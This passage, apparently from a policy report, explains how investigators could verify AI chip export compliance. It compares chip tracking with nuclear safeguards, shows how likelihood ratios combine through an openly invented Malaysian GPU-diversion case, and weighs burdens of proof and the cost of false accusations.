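Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10%, if the inspector also had details of the reactor's design and operation. For a programme that made 500 kg of plutonium, 10% is 50 kg, enough for five to ten warheads by Fischer's figures. The method also can't distinguish plutonium from tritium, another weapons material, because a reactor can use the same spare neutrons to make either. It tests whether the declared total is possible, much as a meter reading limits how much computing a data centre can have done.

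Fetter's method for uranium has a baseline problem similar to the one in measuring chip wear. A tonne of depleted uranium could be left over from making 5.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel. The ratio of two isotopes in the leftovers differs by 10 to 12% between these cases, which is easy to measure. But the amount of one of those isotopes, uranium-234, can vary by more than 10% between natural ores, so an inspector needs to know something about the original ore.

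### Where the comparison with chips fails

A reactor stays where it was built, so the isotopes in its graphite are evidence about a known place, but a chip can be used in several countries and returned to its rack before the next inspection. There are also far more chips than reactors. The South African team could study two enrichment plants for months, but nobody could study every server in a large data centre that closely.

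A chip's wear is only a rough guide to its hours of use, whereas calcium-41 builds up in a reactor's graphite in proportion to the neutrons that pass through it. A training run also leaves an electricity bill and some files, but no residue for an inspector to sample. By contrast, Blix noted that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

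In other ways chips are easier to track. Each one has its own serial number and many have a secret key, whereas a gram of plutonium has neither. But Baker thinks states are probably less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they treat AI security as a lower priority.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose investigators think there is a 5% chance that an operator diverted a shipment. They then make two findings, with likelihood ratios of 5 and 4. If the findings are independent, the ratios multiply:

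1/19 × 5 × 4 = 20/19

Odds of 20 to 19 equal a probability of about 51%. Here, independence means that once we know whether the operator diverted the shipment, one finding doesn't make the other more or less likely.

A second finding often depends on the first. If the first is a customs entry and the second is a news report based on that entry, the second adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%. In general, investigators should multiply the first finding's likelihood ratio by the second finding's likelihood ratio given the first.

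| Second finding | Ratio it adds | Probability of diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, supports diversion | 4 | 51% |
| Partly based on the same source | 1.5 | 28% |
| Repeats the first finding | 1 | 21% |
| Independent, contradicts diversion | 1/4 | 6% |

Evidence from separate sources can also share an error. A sales ledger and a repair file come from different companies, but if an inspector misreads the serial number on the board and looks it up in both, both will lead to the wrong chip.

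Investigators also have to count the tests that found nothing. Suppose they ran two more independent checks on this operator and neither found anything incriminating, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 each. The combined ratio would fall from 20 to 5, and the probability from 51% to 21%. A report that included only the two incriminating findings would be badly misleading even if both were accurate, because readers would conclude that the probability was 51%.

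If two findings contradict each other, it is better to ask how both could be right than to average them, which rarely makes sense. For example, a board serial number and a UUID that point to different places can both be right if a repair shop rebuilt the GPU.

### A worked case

This case is invented, and so are its probabilities. An operator in Johor, Malaysia, buys a server with eight H200s in January 2025. Its logs stop in March 2025 and resume in September 2026. The operator says the server spent those 18 months in a storeroom, waiting for a power connection. In December 2026 investigators have three more findings:

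- All eight GPUs pass a location check that excludes China.
- They are more worn than five months of declared use would explain.
- An independent shop in Penang repaired one of them in February 2026 for memory errors under load, and sent the invoice to a trading company that the operator had never mentioned.

The table lists six explanations for the gap. For each finding, the investigators multiply each explanation's probability by the chance of seeing that finding if the explanation were true, then rescale the column so it sums to 100%.

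| Explanation | At the start | After the location check | After the wear test | After the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In storage, as declared | 45% | 49% | 19% | 2% |
| In storage, but the GPUs were already worn when bought | 5% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Running at the declared site, logs lost | 25% | 27% | 43% | 28% |
| Lent to another company in Malaysia | 15% | 16% | 26% | 66% |
| Taken to China and brought back | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
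| Taken to China and still there | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The location check eliminates only the last explanation, because in the other five the server is in Malaysia today. But a smuggled server is much more likely to stay in China than to come back, so the check still removes most of the initial suspicion of diversion.

The example assumes the wear test had an 80% chance of giving this result if the GPUs had run for most of the gap or were already worn, and a 20% chance if neither was true. Those figures are generous for a method nobody has shown to work on GPUs. The result is evidence against only the operator's explanation.

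The invoice has the largest effect. In the example, the estimated chance of such an invoice is 0.2% if the server was in storage, because an unused GPU is under no load that could make it fail. The chance is 1% if the operator was using the server, because the shop would normally have billed the operator, and 4% if another company had it. It is also 1% if the server was in China, because a local repair would have been easier.

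The operator's statement is now very unlikely to be true, but the probability that the server went to China is only about 2%. An investigator who treated the false statement as proof of diversion would probably be wrong. Lending the server may have been lawful, but it may have broken the rules if the borrower's parent company was Chinese, so the case now depends mainly on who owns the trading company.

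These results depend on the assumed numbers, so the investigators should try others. If they had given "taken to China and brought back" five times as much initial weight, its final probability would be about 10%. The shop's address matters far more. If the shop had been in Shenzhen, and such an invoice had a 4% chance of existing if the server had been in China and a 0.02% chance otherwise, the probability that the server had been in China would be about 88%. The invoice would still be direct evidence for only one of the eight GPUs.

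The next test worth doing is to request the shop's job file. It should show who delivered the GPU, where the shop sent it afterwards and perhaps which server it came from, which could distinguish between the three remaining plausible explanations. The landlord's electricity readings for the storeroom and the hall would also help, by showing whether the server could have been running at the declared site. A more precise wear test would cost more and help much less, because it couldn't distinguish between the three explanations. Another location check would cost little but reveal nothing new about the 18 months.

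### Who has to prove what

How much proof a finding needs depends on its consequences. Prosecutors must prove smuggling beyond reasonable doubt to convict someone, but the US Commerce Department needed only to find a significant risk of diversion to put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

Nuclear inspections work differently again, because the state has to declare its material and let inspectors check it. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the breach was refusing access to information and sites. The board also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", but it did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium to weapons.

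A chip regulator could use a similar verdict of "unable to verify", which is more honest than a guess in either direction. The regulator could attach a separate consequence to it, such as withholding new export licences until the operator provides the missing records. That would give the operator a reason to keep good records without the regulator having to accuse it of smuggling.

An adverse inference goes further by treating missing evidence as a sign that it would have harmed whoever failed to produce it. The strongest example in these nuclear cases is North Korea's reactor fuel. Measurements of selected fuel rods could have shown whether the fuel was the reactor's first load, as North Korea claimed, or whether North Korea had removed an earlier load that might have yielded more plutonium.

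The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) recounts that the agency explained in February 1993 what measures it would need when the reactor fuel was unloaded. North Korea started unloading in May 1994 without those measures. The agency offered three alternatives and saw no technical or safety reason to reject any of them, but within weeks it had permanently lost the chance to select and secure the fuel rods. North Korea knew the evidence mattered, controlled it and could have preserved it, yet the agency concluded only that it could not establish whether North Korea had declared all its plutonium. Some years later, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* still described the agency as "unable to verify" the 1992 declaration.

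South Africa also shredded most of its weapons documents, finishing on 23 March 1993, the day before the president's announcement. There was a good reason not to keep instructions for building a bomb, though the timing looks bad, and the inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months. South Africa had kept its records of the highly enriched uranium in the weapons, which mattered most for the balance. It also withheld some shipping documents to protect its foreign suppliers, so the inspectors relied on other records and on samples to check how it had used the imported uranium.

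A missing log should count heavily against an operator that had a duty to keep it and lost it after investigators asked for it. Suppose 30% of operators who divert chips lose their logs after such a request, compared with 2% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is then 15, which raises a 5% probability of diversion to 44%. If the monitoring software deleted the log after 15 days by default, long before anyone asked for it, the ratio is close to 1. Missing access records also shouldn't count against an operator if its former landlord went bankrupt and threw them away. If an operator refuses to hand over a log and later says it is lost, investigators should avoid counting the missing log twice.

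### The cost of a false accusation

Of 100 operators who each have a 51% probability of diversion, about 49 are innocent. Whether to act at that level depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause. Acting makes sense if

probability of diversion > F / (F + M)

where F is the harm from acting against an innocent operator and M is the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. If cutting off an innocent company's chip supply is four times as harmful as leaving a diverter alone, the threshold is 80%. A surprise visit costs an innocent operator perhaps a day's disruption. If missing a diverter is 19 times worse than that, the threshold for a visit is only 5%. The same 51% therefore justifies an inspection but not a ban.

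A falsely accused cloud company might lose its supplier, its lender and its largest customer before it could find the paperwork to clear itself. False accusations would also make later investigations harder, because honest operators would hesitate to hand over imperfect records. South Africa's discrepancy shrank because the plant's staff helped explain it. Blix told the Security Council that errors in such declarations were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up.

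Even a well-founded demand can lead a state to cut off the access inspectors already have. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty 15 days after the IAEA's board called on it to open the two suspected waste sites, though it also blamed a US military exercise with South Korea. Fischer describes the special-inspection procedure as "very confrontational".

It is usually better to give an operator the list of discrepancies and a deadline before publishing anything. For the operator with 10,000 chips, a fair first finding would be that 450 chips listed by serial number are neither present nor certified as scrapped, and that about 200 of them may have been thrown away. The operator would then have 60 days to help trace the rest.
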